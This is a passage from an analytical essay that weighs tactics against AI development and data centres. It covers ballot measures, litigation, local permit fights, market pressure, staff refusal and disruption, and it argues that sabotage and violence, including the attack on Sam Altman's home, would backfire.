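Signalling works if it makes politicians think they could lose votes. Marches of a few hundred people don't do that, and the pool of likely marchers is limited, since only 10 percent of Americans had attended any protest in the previous year, according to YouGov's *Protests* (2026). Ballot measures send a clearer signal. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed restrictions in all but one. Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) calls this the largest wave of such votes on record. The main danger is that one party adopts the issue and the other turns against it.

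Litigation needs a law or permit that a judge can enforce or annul, and for now these mostly concern buildings. In 2018 Apple abandoned a $1 billion data centre at Athenry in Ireland after objectors had taken its approval to the Supreme Court. In 2024 a Chilean court made Google rethink a project in Santiago because the company had not properly considered how climate change would affect the city's water. If Congress passed something like Schiff's bill, opponents could challenge the approval of a model, as West Germans challenged reactor licences. Victories in court can also provoke governments, as in Ireland, which passed legislation so that large planning applications bypass local councils.

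For opponents of data centres, local permit fights are the tactic with the best evidence behind it. At Zeewolde in the Netherlands, residents lost the council vote on a Meta data centre in December 2021 but kept pressing parliament. Within months the government had halted new projects of that size, a party opposed to the data centre had won the local elections, and the Senate had blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up in July 2022, and the Dutch rules that followed still confine the largest data centres to two places. In Ireland, by contrast, the electricity grid operator imposed a pause around Dublin because it feared blackouts, so when the pause lapsed in December 2025 campaigners had no political decision to defend. Permit fights could most obviously backfire if state governments take the power away from towns, as Texas did over fracking.

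This is much less certain to slow AI, because computing power would run short only if local opposition spread to most of the good sites.

Market pressure suits narrow demands that a company can meet cheaply, such as dropping one feature or one contract. It is unlikely to stop the race to build more powerful systems. Harrison gave three reasons in 2023: the companies weren't building AI for near-term profit, AI had too many uses to boycott, and many of the most advanced models were free, which left customers with little leverage. Pressure could also do harm if it moved customers from a more cautious company to a less cautious one.

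Staff refusal has a better record, because Google's employees won their demands over Project Maven within months. Skilled researchers are still hard to replace, and they know more about the risks than outside protesters do. But the pledge Google's employees won lasted only seven years, and if AI systems take over more of the research, refusing to work will give employees less leverage. Staff who resign in protest may also leave the work to people with fewer doubts.

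Nonviolent disruption meets some of Kolb's conditions for winning concessions, since many Americans distrust both parties on AI and elites are partly divided. But blocking a door attracts publicity more than it creates a crisis. Harrison thinks disrupting well-known AI conferences is worth considering, partly because social movement experts he cites rated strategic disruption highly, but he warns that it could alienate sympathetic researchers inside the companies. The experiments on public reactions also suggest that extreme tactics may do the most harm when an issue is new, in which case they could hurt AI campaigners more than they hurt climate campaigners.

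Property destruction raised the cost of crop trials because they stood in open fields and often belonged to small public institutes. AI companies can afford guards, repairs and spare capacity. Harrison considered sabotage of the AI chip supply and rejected it. He argued that governments value chips so much that they would respond with a severe crackdown, and he doubted that scarcity would change what the companies want. Damage to a data centre could also cut off services unrelated to AI, and the people who lost them would have little sympathy for the cause.

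Advocates of AI safety who condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home argued that violence would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. They also feared that officials would treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international agreement harder. Past cases support the first two claims. The killings at Lemóniz drove people out of the anti-nuclear movement, and the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences ended in prison sentences and new laws. The third claim is more speculative, although the British government became Huntingdon's banker and insurer.

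Violence had the most effect when it frightened a few irreplaceable people, such as the engineers at Lemóniz. AI development, by contrast, involves thousands of researchers and several competing companies, and the government regards it as strategic. Public sympathy for violence is also scarce. Weeks after the April attacks, 84 percent of Americans said that politicians are never justified in calling for violence against their enemies, according to YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), and probably few would make an exception for campaigners.

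Local officials may face the greatest danger. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, reports Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's view that attackers may target them instead as technology executives improve their protection. Councillors have no bodyguards, and they are the officials residents have most often persuaded at public meetings. If threats lead them to hold fewer meetings, opponents of data centres will lose their most effective tactic.
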